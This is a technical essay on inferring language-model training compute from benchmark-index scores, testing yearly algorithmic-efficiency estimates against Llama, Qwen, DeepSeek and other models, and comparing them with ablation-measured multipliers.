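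Its true ratio is also uncertain. Epoch AI lists 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama 3.1-8B but 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama 3-8B, a model of the same size that Meta released three months earlier. The larger figure implies 25 trillion training tokens by the 6ND rule, and the smaller one implies 15 trillion. The 405B model's compute implies just under 16 trillion, so the smaller figure looks more likely, and the table uses it. With the larger figure, the true ratio would be 32, the prediction 8.9 and the fold error 3.6.

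The pooled slope of 0.22 does worse, and its errors are more systematic. It gives ratios of 8.5 for LLaMA, 7.9 for Llama 2 and 8.7 for Llama 3.1, all too low. This bias led Ho and colleagues to estimate k within families, and it appears here in cases where the true ratio is known.

### The same test on published scores

Fitted slopes make the index look more accurate than it is, because fitting a line through four models averages out some of the noise in their scores. An analyst estimating the compute ratio of two particular models has only their two scores.

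A table that Epoch AI published in late 2025 gives ECI scores and training compute for enough models to repeat the test in this stricter form. A line through each family's scores has a slope of 5.6 ECI points per factor of e in compute for LLaMA, 6.6 for Llama 2 and 2.6 for Llama 3.1. The average is 4.9. Rescaling the paper's k with the two anchor models gives 4.0, so the rough conversion between the two scales is off by about a fifth.

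The next table covers every family in that data with at least a fourfold range of compute, except Gemma 2 and Phi-3, which Google and Microsoft trained partly on the outputs of other models. For each of the three families above, the reference slope is again the average of the other two families' slopes. For Llama 3, it is the average of the LLaMA and Llama 2 slopes, because Llama 3 is closely related to Llama 3.1. For the remaining families, it is the average of all three.

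| Family and sizes | ECI scores | True compute ratio | Predicted ratio | Fold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B to 32B | 104.5, 118.0 | 22 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Falcon, 7B to 180B | 95.7, 113.6 | 60 | 38 | 1.6 |
| LLaMA, 7B to 65B | 96.6, 110.9 | 14 | 22 | 1.6 |
| MPT, 7B to 30B | 94.9, 99.7 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemma, 2B to 7B | 94.8, 111.1 | 6.9 | 27 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | 116.0, 122.0 | 11 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
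| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 98.8, 116.4 | 9.6 | 73 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | 118.4, 128.1 | 53 | 4.9 | 11 |

Half of the predictions are within a factor of two, and the other half are off by a factor of about four or more. Some are too high and others too low, so no single correction to the slope would fix the errors. Among the three original Meta families, a wider range of compute goes with a smaller gap in score. Llama 3.1 has by far the widest range and the smallest gap, while Llama 2 has the narrowest range and the largest gap.

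The geometric mean of the eight true ratios is about 15. Guessing 15 every time would have given a median fold error of 1.9, compared with 2.8 for the index. This comparison is crude and unfair to the index, because nobody could have known the right constant in advance, but a useful measure of compute should still beat a constant guess within families, where conditions are most favourable.

Llama 2 shows how noisy the steps between individual models are. Its 34B model used two and a half times the compute of the 13B but scored 0.1 points lower, while the 70B used twice the compute of the 34B and scored ten points higher. At the reference slope, those score changes would imply compute ratios of about 1 and 11. Because of this scatter, the slope of the Llama 2 line has a standard error of about two points.

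The R² values of these lines are a poor guide to which family's compute can be predicted. They are 0.99 for LLaMA, 0.84 for Llama 2 and 0.97 for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 lies close to a straight line but still has the largest error in the table, because its line has a different slope from the other two.

Newer families would make a better test, but the same data has no ECI scores for the 8B, 14B and 32B Qwen3 models or the 13B OLMo 2, though it does list their compute. The only Qwen3 model from a 2025 open release with both figures is the 235B. It is a mixture-of-experts model that used less compute than the 32B (4.8 × 10^24 FLOP against 7.1 × 10^24), so it wouldn't belong on the same trend line as the smaller models even if they had scores.

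### Why Llama 3.1 looks so flat

Ho and colleagues could not explain the low slope for Llama 3.1. They say they are more suspicious of it than of the other two slopes, but they keep it because they have no strong reason to exclude it. Several explanations are possible, and some are more plausible than others.

Over-training means training a small model on far more text than would make the best use of the compute. Developers do this because a small model is cheaper to run. The usual yardstick is Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained in 2022 to be compute-optimal, with the balance of size and text that gets the most from its compute. Epoch AI's table gives 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, 39 for Llama 3.1-405B and about 1,900 for Llama 3.1-8B. LLaMA-7B, an earlier model of similar size to Llama 3.1-8B, had only about 140.

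It is tempting to say that all this extra text made the 8B unusually good for its size and so narrowed the gap to the 405B. But the extra text also counts as compute. A standard formula for pretraining loss, which Ruan and colleagues quote, makes the effect clearer:

loss = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants for a given recipe (this b is not the efficiency term). If a family's models all train on the same text, the D term is the same for all of them, and the larger models gain only through N. In an over-trained small model, the N term can still fall a lot, so putting more compute into parameters brings an unusually large improvement.

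At 20 tokens per parameter, the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the 8B would have trained a model with about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. By the formula, that model would have had a lower loss. The 8B therefore does worse than its compute allows, while the 405B, which is close to the optimal balance, does not. This makes the line between them steeper than the line through compute-optimal models. On this reasoning, over-training should raise k, but Llama 3.1's k is low.

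The formula describes loss, and benchmark scores may behave differently, so it isn't conclusive. But other families also suggest that over-training is probably not the main cause. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B's code training alone used about 3,800 tokens per parameter, twice as many as Llama 3.1-8B's training, yet its family has a slope of 4.4 ECI points, close to the average. Gemma 2B was trained on more than a thousand tokens per parameter, and its family has the steepest slope in the table, at 8.5.

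Distillation would at least lower the slope. If Meta had trained the 8B on the outputs of a larger model, the 8B would have gained capability from compute not counted in its own total, and the gap to the 405B would have shrunk. As far as Ho and colleagues know, Meta did not distill the smaller Llama 3.1 models. Meta has described using the 405B to improve them during post-training, which is a milder form of distillation. But Llama 3 came out three months before the 405B, so help from the finished 405B can't explain why Llama 3's slope between the 8B and the 70B is 2.5 points, as low as that of Llama 3.1.

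Ho and colleagues say that each family had four models, but Meta released Llama 3.1 in only three sizes. In Epoch AI's data, exactly four Llama 3.1 entries have a score: the instruction-tuned 8B, 70B and 405B, and the base 405B. These are probably the four in the paper, in which case the line is based on only three amounts of compute. The base 405B scores 129.7 and the tuned one 128.1, although the pretraining was the same. Dropping the base version lowers the slope slightly, from 2.6 to 2.5, so including it did not cause the anomaly.

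Noise in the index is a much stronger candidate, and nearly all of it comes from the 8B. In another release of the scores, Epoch AI puts Llama 3.1-8B at 115.6 instead of 118.4, while the 70B and the 405B move by less than 0.2 points. The 8B's change raises the slope through the three tuned models from 2.5 to 3.2. In the 2026 data, Epoch AI gives the 8B an interval from 104.6 to 121.0, so the slope between the 8B and the 405B could be anywhere from 2.0 to 6.2 points, even if the 405B's score were exactly right. LLaMA's 5.6 is inside that range. From the 8B's score alone, we can say only that the slope is probably low.

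Llama 3.1 is not the only flat family, though, and this is hard to put down to one noisy score. Llama 3 has a slope of 2.5, and the step from Qwen2.5-32B to Qwen2.5-72B has one of 1.6. All of these models score above 115. The families with steeper slopes lie mostly below that, and several of them flatten as they go up:

| Family | Slope of the first step | Slope of the last step |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 6.5 (7B to 13B) | 3.1 (33B to 65B) |
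| Falcon | 6.7 (7B to 40B) | 3.3 (40B to 180B) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.4 (1.5B to 7B) | 3.4 (7B to 32B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.0 (8B to 70B) | 1.5 (70B to 405B) |

The slopes are in ECI points per factor of e in compute. Llama 2 is the exception, with a ten-point jump at the top of its range. Each step depends on only two scores, so any one figure could be far off, but the pattern suggests that ECI rises more slowly as compute increases, and that Llama 3.1 looks flat because it is further along that curve.

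The data can't rule out that instruction tuning, rather than a bend in the underlying curve, could explain why the newer families look flatter. The scores for the older families are from base models, while most of those for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 are from instruction-tuned ones. Tuning raises Qwen2.5-72B's score by four points but lowers Llama 3.1-405B's by almost two. It would flatten the newer families if it helps small models more than large ones. Scores for the base versions of Llama 3.1-8B and 70B would help separate the two explanations.

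If the bend is real, it matters most for current frontier models, which score far above every family in these tables. Converting their scores with LLaMA's slope extrapolates a line fitted between 97 and 111 to 150 and beyond. If the slope is shallower at the top, the same gap in score corresponds to much more compute, and the same noise in the score causes a much larger error in the compute estimate. At 2.5 points per factor of e, the noise floor for DeepSeek-V3 would rise from 3.3 to almost 7.

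### What the spread does to the yearly rate

The sixfold yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues give as their central estimate also depends on k. It equals exp(Δb/k), where Δb is the yearly rise in the efficiency term among frontier models, and the choice of family changes it a great deal:

| Family supplying k | k | Δb per year | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
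| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The slope k enters this calculation twice. Frontier models become more capable and use more compute each year, and Δb is the rise in capability minus k times the growth in log compute. With a lower k, compute accounts for less of the rise and better recipes account for more, so Δb is larger. The calculation then divides this larger Δb by the smaller k.

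The three pairs of values in the table fit a simple relation almost exactly:

Δb = 0.61 − 1.75k

We calculate that the frontier models in the analysis gained about 0.61 capability units a year, while their compute grew by a factor of exp(1.75), or 5.8. Putting the pooled slope of 0.22 into the same relation gives a 2.8-fold yearly fall, close to the 2.7-fold fall that Ho and colleagues report with that slope. Nearly all of the difference between the central estimates therefore comes from k.

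Under this relation, underestimating k also distorts the yearly rate far more than overestimating k by the same amount. Raising k from 0.168 to 0.20 cuts the rate from about 6.6-fold to 3.7-fold, while lowering it by slightly more, to 0.12, raises the rate to about 28-fold. (The paper's figure is 20-fold, presumably because it uses the slope before rounding.)

Leaving out Llama 3.1 would lower the central estimate to about fourfold and remove most of the spread. Its noisy 8B score is a fair reason to give it less weight. But treating its low slope as an outlier is risky, because Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have equally low slopes and all three are closer to the frontier than LLaMA or Llama 2. For frontier models, the higher yearly rates therefore deserve more weight than doubts about Llama 3.1 alone would suggest.

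## Predicting compute across open models with different recipes

Two models from one family share an efficiency term, so if their compute equivalents miss the true compute ratio, the conversion is wrong. Between models with different recipes, a miss proves nothing by itself, because the analyst can always put it down to a better or worse recipe. The problem arises in four steps:

1. A model's index score C gives its compute equivalent, exp((C − b_ref)/k).
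2. The compute equivalent divided by the model's actual compute F is, by definition, the efficiency of its recipe relative to the reference.
3. Nobody measures that efficiency separately. It comes from the subtraction b = C − k log F, so it takes whatever value makes the two compute figures agree.
4. No combination of score and compute can therefore contradict the conversion.

DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on ECI and used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while Llama 3.1-405B scores 129.1 and used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 4.0 ECI points per factor of e in compute, Meta's recipe would need about 10^26 FLOP to match DeepSeek-V3, so DeepSeek's recipe looks 31 times as efficient. That ratio would have been 380 if DeepSeek-V3 had scored ten points higher and 2.6 if it had scored ten points lower, and an analyst could have accepted any of the three.

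Avoiding this problem requires replacing step 3 with a way to determine efficiency that doesn't use the later model's own compute. Within a family, the shared recipe determines the efficiency, and training experiments can measure it directly. For released models with different recipes, the usual substitute is the historical trend in efficiency.

### A prediction that can fail

The test starts from an earlier model with known compute F₀ and score C₀. If the amount of compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of g each year, a model released t years later with score C₁ should need

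predicted compute = F₀ × exp((C₁ − C₀)/k) / g^t

The factor g^t accounts for the improvement in recipes. The analyst estimates g from models released before the later one, so the prediction does not use the later model's disclosed compute and can be tested against it. When the two scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and k has no effect. The prediction then relies on the index only to establish that the two models are equally capable.

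A missed prediction still doesn't show which part failed. The slope, the yearly rate or the index scores could be wrong, or the later model could have an unusually good or bad recipe. The rate also depends on which models it describes. Most estimates of g are based on record-setting models, and an ordinary model released on the same day will usually need more compute to reach the same score.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

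The sixfold yearly fall that Ho and colleagues give as their central estimate is one of several they obtained from largely the same data:

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes from families, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Slopes from families, most efficient models | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| One pooled slope, most capable models | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
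| One pooled slope, most efficient models | 3.5-fold | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| Least squares on compute and release date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Models within the same capability band | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

The most capable models are those that had the highest score of any model when they came out, and the most efficient are those that had the highest efficiency term b. The most efficient models may be quite small.

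The least-squares method fits compute and release date together. It estimates a yearly gain of 0.37 capability units and a yearly 20-fold fall in required compute, which imply a slope k of about 0.12, compared with 0.22 in the pooled fit without dates. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't cleanly separate the effect of better recipes from that of more compute.

The capability-band method does not use k. For each band, 0.3 units wide, Ho and colleagues took the first model in it and every later model in the band that used less compute than all those before it, then fitted a line through them. They call this method "quite unreliable", and its results differ widely even between bands that mostly overlap. The estimated yearly fall in compute is 300-fold for models scoring from 1.3 to 1.6 and tenfold for those scoring from 1.4 to 1.7. The width of the bands may partly explain this.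 At k = 0.168, 0.3 units correspond to a sixfold difference in compute, so compute can seem to fall sixfold with no improvement in recipes if the first model is at the top of the band and a later one is at the bottom.

They also held compute roughly fixed and measured the rise in capability. The median rise was 0.4 units a year, which at k = 0.168 corresponds to an 11-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

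An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects other researchers' estimates, including two of about threefold a year, and gives its own best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. It is somewhat reassuring that the estimates agree on growth of several times a year, but many of them share assumptions. For example, one statistical model treats all developers as having equally good recipes at any given date. According to the essay, the researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could have made the estimated growth up to nine times too fast.

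### Scher's thresholds

Aaron Scher used the Artificial Analysis index instead of the ECI in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He set a threshold every five points on the index, starting at 5. For each threshold, he found the models that reached or passed it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to their log compute over time.

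The median threshold gave a 16-fold yearly fall. Scher also averaged the rates on a log scale, giving more weight to thresholds he trusted more, and got a 57-fold fall. These figures measure how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability, which Scher distinguishes from how quickly better algorithms improve the best models.

The individual rates vary widely. At a score of 45, a line through six models released within seven months gives a nearly 30,000-fold fall in compute per year, while at 50 a line through two models gives a twofold fall. The median is the safer summary because leaving out the threshold at 45 would barely change it but would cut the weighted average from 57 to about 25.

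The low thresholds have a different problem because the data contains few weak early models. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. The method therefore treats GPT-4's compute as the amount originally needed to score 5, which is surely too much. Scher gave the two lowest thresholds less weight for this reason.

A commenter objected that the results depended heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient recipes, so almost any successor would look like a breakthrough. Scher had already tested for this by removing one record-setting model at a time, finding the new record-setters, and refitting the line. Llama 3.1-405B set a record at only one threshold, and even there it was not the most influential model. With both models removed, the weighted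 average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

The commenter accepted the point about the two models but still thought the method was unreliable, because choices that should matter little changed the answer a lot. Scher's own check, which leaves out one model at a time, supports this. Depending on the model left out, the estimated yearly fall in compute ranges from about 8-fold to 17,000-fold at a score of 40, and from almost no change to ten-millionfold at a score of 10. The check makes a rapid fall more credible but leaves its size very uncertain.

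### Predictions from Llama 2-70B

The predictions start from Llama 2-70B because Meta disclosed its parameter and token counts and released it in July 2023, before most of the models with known compute. Its training used 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and its ECI score is 113.1. The table predicts the compute of eight later open models from their scores and release dates, using 4.0 ECI points per factor of e and yearly rates of 6 and 16. The score of 144 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp comes from Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page.

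| Later model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Predicted at 6-fold a year | Fold error | Predicted at 16-fold a year | Fold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3 × 10^23 | 7.4 × 10^23 | 1.7 (high) | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1.5 (low) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.0 (low) | 8.8 × 10^22 | 8.1 (low) |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 5.3 (low) | 2.7 × 10^24 | 14 (low) |
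| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^24 | 2.7 (high) | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 (low) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.1 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.4 (low) | 5.5 × 10^23 | 7.4 (low) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 (high) | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.1 (low) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 9.4 (high) | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 (high) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 9.7 (high) | 4.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 (low) |

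The median fold error is just under 3 at the sixfold rate and 1.8 at the 16-fold rate. Guessing 3 × 10^24 FLOP for every model would have done better than either, with a median fold error of about 1.7, though nobody could have known to guess that value in advance.

The 16-fold rate predicts training compute well for the models from DeepSeek and Moonshot but badly for three of the four from Meta. This makes sense because Scher's rate comes from the models that used the least training compute at each capability level, and Meta's models were not among them.

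At the sixfold rate, the largest errors are for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Kimi K2.5, the two reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that such models brought a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A trend fitted mostly to older models would miss both the jump and the faster improvement. Kimi K2.5 is also the only model in the table released after both studies, so its estimate is the closest to a true forecast.

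The choice of slope matters less for these predictions than for a plain compute equivalent. A lower slope means that the same gap in score corresponds to more compute, but it also implies faster progress in recipes, and the two effects partly cancel. The fold error for Kimi K2.5 is about 7 with Llama 2's slope and its fourfold yearly rate, and about 15 with Llama 3.1's slope and its 20-fold yearly rate. The starting model matters more, since starting from DeepSeek-V3 instead of Llama 2-70B cuts the error for Kimi K2.5 at the sixfold rate from 9.7 to 3.5.

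### Three matched pairs

Comparing two models of similar capability makes the conversion simpler, because little or nothing depends on k.

Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same developer that uses about three billion parameters per token. Training Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, including a 10% allowance for post-training, and training Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10^23. The newer model came out seven and a half months later and did better on the benchmarks with an eleventh of the compute. Some of its advantage comes from longer reasoning, since it produced about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests. But the base versions of the two models, before post-training, were very close in ability, so reasoning doesn't explain the whole reduction in compute.

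Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3 came out five months apart. Llama 3.1-405B used nearly twelve times as much compute but scored four ECI points lower. Their scores' confidence intervals overlap, so it is safest to treat the models as equally capable and the twelvefold difference in compute as a rough minimum.

The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter describes a comparison that holds compute fixed instead. GPT-3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b used about the same amount, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU. The comparison converts that improvement into compute using the relation between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, which gives a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Over the five years between the releases, this compounds to a total gain of between 40-fold and 4,000-fold. The compute figure for gpt-oss-20b is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not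 disclosed how many tokens it used to train the model.

| Pair | Time apart | Observed saving | At 6-fold a year | At 16-fold | At 57-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.5 months | at least 11 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 | 5 months | about 12 or more | 2.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-3, gpt-oss-20b | 5.2 years | 40 to 4,000 | 11,000 | 1.8 million | 1.3 billion |

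The slower rates predict too small a saving over a few months, and even the sixfold rate predicts too large a saving over five years. Progress may have sped up, but a constant rate would also produce this pattern, because part of the difference between two recipes is unrelated to time. If one developer is D times as efficient as another at any given time, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the observed saving over t years is D × g^t. Converting that to a yearly rate gives g × D^(1/t). A threefold difference between developers would therefore inflate the yearly rate about 14-fold for models five months apart, but only by about a quarter for models five years apart.

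The short pairs are also not a random sample. Scher chose the two Qwen models partly because both were near the frontier of efficiency when they came out, and people compare DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1-405B because the contrast is so striking. Long-run comparisons are less affected by this selection, and they make the highest rates hard to believe. According to the newsletter essay, a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3's recipe a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their algorithms don't look that different. Its author thinks better data explains much of the gain.

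### Scher's forecast for September 2026

Scher also forecast how far the compute needed for a given score would fall in a year, a period that has now ended. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. Scher predicted that a year later the least compute used to reach 65 would be around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The commenter who had criticized the study predicted 3 × 10^23, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

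Scoring the forecast is difficult because the index has changed. Scher used version 3.0, which averaged ten tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 4.3 was in use by the deadline and kept only three of those tests, which together carried a quarter of the total weight. VentureBeat reported that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came out in January 2026. In August the best model scored 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), so no model then met the forecast's literal wording.

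The threshold therefore has to be converted to the version 4.0 scale. A score of 65 would become 42 if it fell by as many points as the top scores did, or about 45 if it fell by the same proportion. It could be lower for some models. The blog datamager, which reconstructed old leaderboards from archived pages, found that one version change moved published scores by about 30% on average and by up to 50% for the worst-hit model. The best converted threshold would be DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's own score on the new version. DeepSeek V3.2's score is not a substitute, because Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3.2* page shows that model is a separate release from December 2025.

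The strongest candidates are small Qwen models from Alibaba. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gives version 4.0 scores for several of them. Without a token count, their training compute is uncertain, but it can be bracketed using the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba used for Qwen2.5 and the 36 trillion that Epoch AI's compute figures imply for Qwen3.

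| Model | Parameters used per token | Index score (version) | Compute with 18 trillion tokens | Compute with 36 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 3 billion | 37 (4.0) | 3.2 × 10^23 | 6.5 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 3 billion | 32 (4.1.1) | 3.2 × 10^23 | 6.5 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3.5 122B A10B | 10 billion | 42 (4.0) | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | 42 (4.0) | 2.9 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
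| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 52 (4.1.1) | 2.9 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 |

Qwen 3.8 27B almost certainly qualifies. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that the model came within a point of a much newer and larger DeepSeek model. Although it fits on a laptop, it is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, so it would have taken more compute to train than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp if it was trained on more than about 23 trillion tokens.

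The result therefore depends on whether a model with three billion active parameters qualifies. Qwen3.5 35B A3B falls short by at least five points under either translation. Its successor, Qwen3.6 35B A3B, may have closed that gap. It came out on 16 April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B* page. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash* gives its score on version 4.1.1 as 32, but that can't be compared directly with scores on version 4.0. Doubleword, which offers the model, lists it at 18.2 on version 4.3, so its score nearly halved within a couple of months although the model had not changed.

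If Qwen3.6 35B A3B qualifies, the compute needed fell roughly 6- to 12-fold in the year. Scher's central estimate would then be too low by a factor of 1.7 to 3.4, and the commenter's by a factor of at most 2.2. If the qualifying model with the least training compute is Qwen3.5 122B A10B, the fall was only two- to fourfold. That result would fall outside the commenter's interval, perhaps only just, and near the upper end of Scher's. All these figures are based on upper limits for the minimum compute, since a model from another developer may qualify with less.

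The forecast will most likely pass, with less progress than its central estimate. But its interval ran from a twofold to a 200-fold fall, so nearly every yearly rate in the literature would have passed too. A forecast in terms of the ECI would have been easier to score, because Epoch AI adds new benchmarks to the same scale. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score of 144 would be the natural threshold.

### How much recipes differ at the same date

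A yearly trend can predict a single model's compute only if models released around the same time have similar recipes. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how far this is from true. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and fitted

log-odds of score = β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

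The score is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options per question, after a correction for guessing. Because this is a single benchmark, the results are noisier than they would be for an index. The period effect captures progress that all developers shared, and the developer effect captures a lasting advantage of one company. The remainder is specific to one model. Dividing any of these effects by β and raising 10 to that power gives the equivalent compute multiplier.

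In the fit, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5, or by about 3.4 a year, which is close to the lower estimates from the indices. The developer multipliers, measured against small developers, range from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Nvidia. Microsoft, whose small Phi models score unusually high for their compute, has a multiplier of 60.5. The published coefficients also imply multipliers of about 5 for Meta, 6 for Google, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen team and 23 for the Chinese company 01.AI.

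DeepSeek's low figure is surprising, since DeepSeek-V3 needed much less compute than Llama 3.1-405B. A data error probably explains it. Mertens and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about what the 6ND rule gives with total instead of active parameters. This makes the model look 18 times less efficient than it was. DeepSeek's multiplier, as estimated from the published data, is also imprecise, with a standard error nearly as large as the estimated effect.

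Large differences remain after allowing for compute, period and developer. Among models from the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th percentile. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the factor is 186. Compute, date and developer together explain only 53% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores across the full sample.

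The 41-fold spread limits how accurately a single model's compute can be predicted. If the spread is symmetric, a prediction that gets the developer and period exactly right will be within a factor of 6.4 for four models out of five. If it is also bell-shaped on a log scale, the median error is a factor of about 2.7. Predicting one model from another involves the peculiarities of both, which raises the median error to a factor of about 4, and one prediction in five will be off by more than a factor of 14. The errors in the predictions from Llama 2-70B are about as large as these figures imply.

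The true limit for an index is probably somewhat lower, because averaging many benchmarks removes some noise and counting inactive parameters adds false variation. It may be higher for large models. When Mertens and colleagues split the main developers' models at the median compute, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the log-odds in the smaller half but only 0.47 in the larger. This agrees with the flattening of ECI scores within families. If the scores of large models are as scattered as those of the whole group, the lower slope widens the 41-fold spread to about 500-fold.

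The spread also inflates rates of progress based on the model that used the least compute at each level, just as errors in compute figures do. With differences this large, compute requirements would seem to fall nearly threefold as the number of models grew from ten to fifty, even if the average recipe had not improved. Mertens and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind at a fixed score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, where the compute needed fell 50-fold among the main developers but 8,000-fold with small developers included.

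Averages over many models are much more reliable than single predictions. If errors are independent across models, the typical error is a factor of about 4.3 for one model but about 1.4 for the average of sixteen. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, such as a wrong slope or a benchmark that favours newer models.

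## Adding up the gains measured in ablations

Ablations are controlled experiments that change one component of a recipe at a time. They measure efficiency without using index scores, so researchers can use them to independently check the large gains inferred from released models. If those gains are real and come mostly from known innovations, the product of the innovations' measured multipliers should roughly equal the inferred total. If the product is far smaller, the inferred total is too high, the ablations leave out something important, or the gains are larger at scales nobody has tested.

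### Multipliers that change with compute

Researchers usually give a compute multiplier as one number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function of compute instead:

f(C) = C / (compute the new recipe needs to match the old recipe at C)

If f is the same at every C, a researcher can measure it on a small model and apply it to a large one. If f rises with C, the gain is scale-dependent, as happens in an index when the newer recipe has the steeper slope k.

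Loss curves show which case applies. As compute grows, a model's loss approaches a floor, which reflects how unpredictable the text itself is. The distance above the floor tends to follow a power law:

loss − floor = A × C^(−α)

A and α are constants for each recipe. The multiplier between two recipes is constant if they have the same α, and grows in proportion to C^(1 − α_old/α_new) if the newer recipe has a larger α.

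### The 22,000-fold total

Researchers usually use ablation studies to try to explain a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated this gain in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, before the ECI existed. They collected results for about 230 language models on WikiText and Penn Treebank, standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They fitted a formula for loss in which each parameter and training token becomes more effective by a fixed percentage every year. In their preferred fit, better recipes double the effect of a given amount of compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

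Extending a rate of about this size from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000 figure. Gundlach and colleagues say the total covers 2012–2023, but the original calculation starts in 2014, the year of the earliest model with known compute. Doubling every eight months for eleven years would give about 93,000.

The total is also very uncertain. Over nine years, the interval for the doubling time implies a gain of anywhere from 190-fold to 17-million-fold. The 2024 paper acknowledges that no pair of models in its data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

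The total measures how well models predict text and excludes post-training by design. A capability index also reflects post-training and training data that developers choose because it resembles the benchmarks. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that Qwen3 has practically the same architecture as Llama 2 and owes its far better benchmark results almost entirely to its data. Much of that improvement might not appear in the loss on ordinary web text. In a reply to Millidge's post, a coauthor of the Gundlach paper confirmed that its multipliers are defined on loss and do not explain capabilities more broadly. So even if ablations accounted for the whole 22,000, they would support multipliers from an index only indirectly.

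### Ablations on small models

Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about 2,000 times smaller than Llama 2-7B. (The transformer is the architecture behind nearly all current language models.) They changed one component at a time, tried several learning rates for each version, and measured the compute needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

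| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
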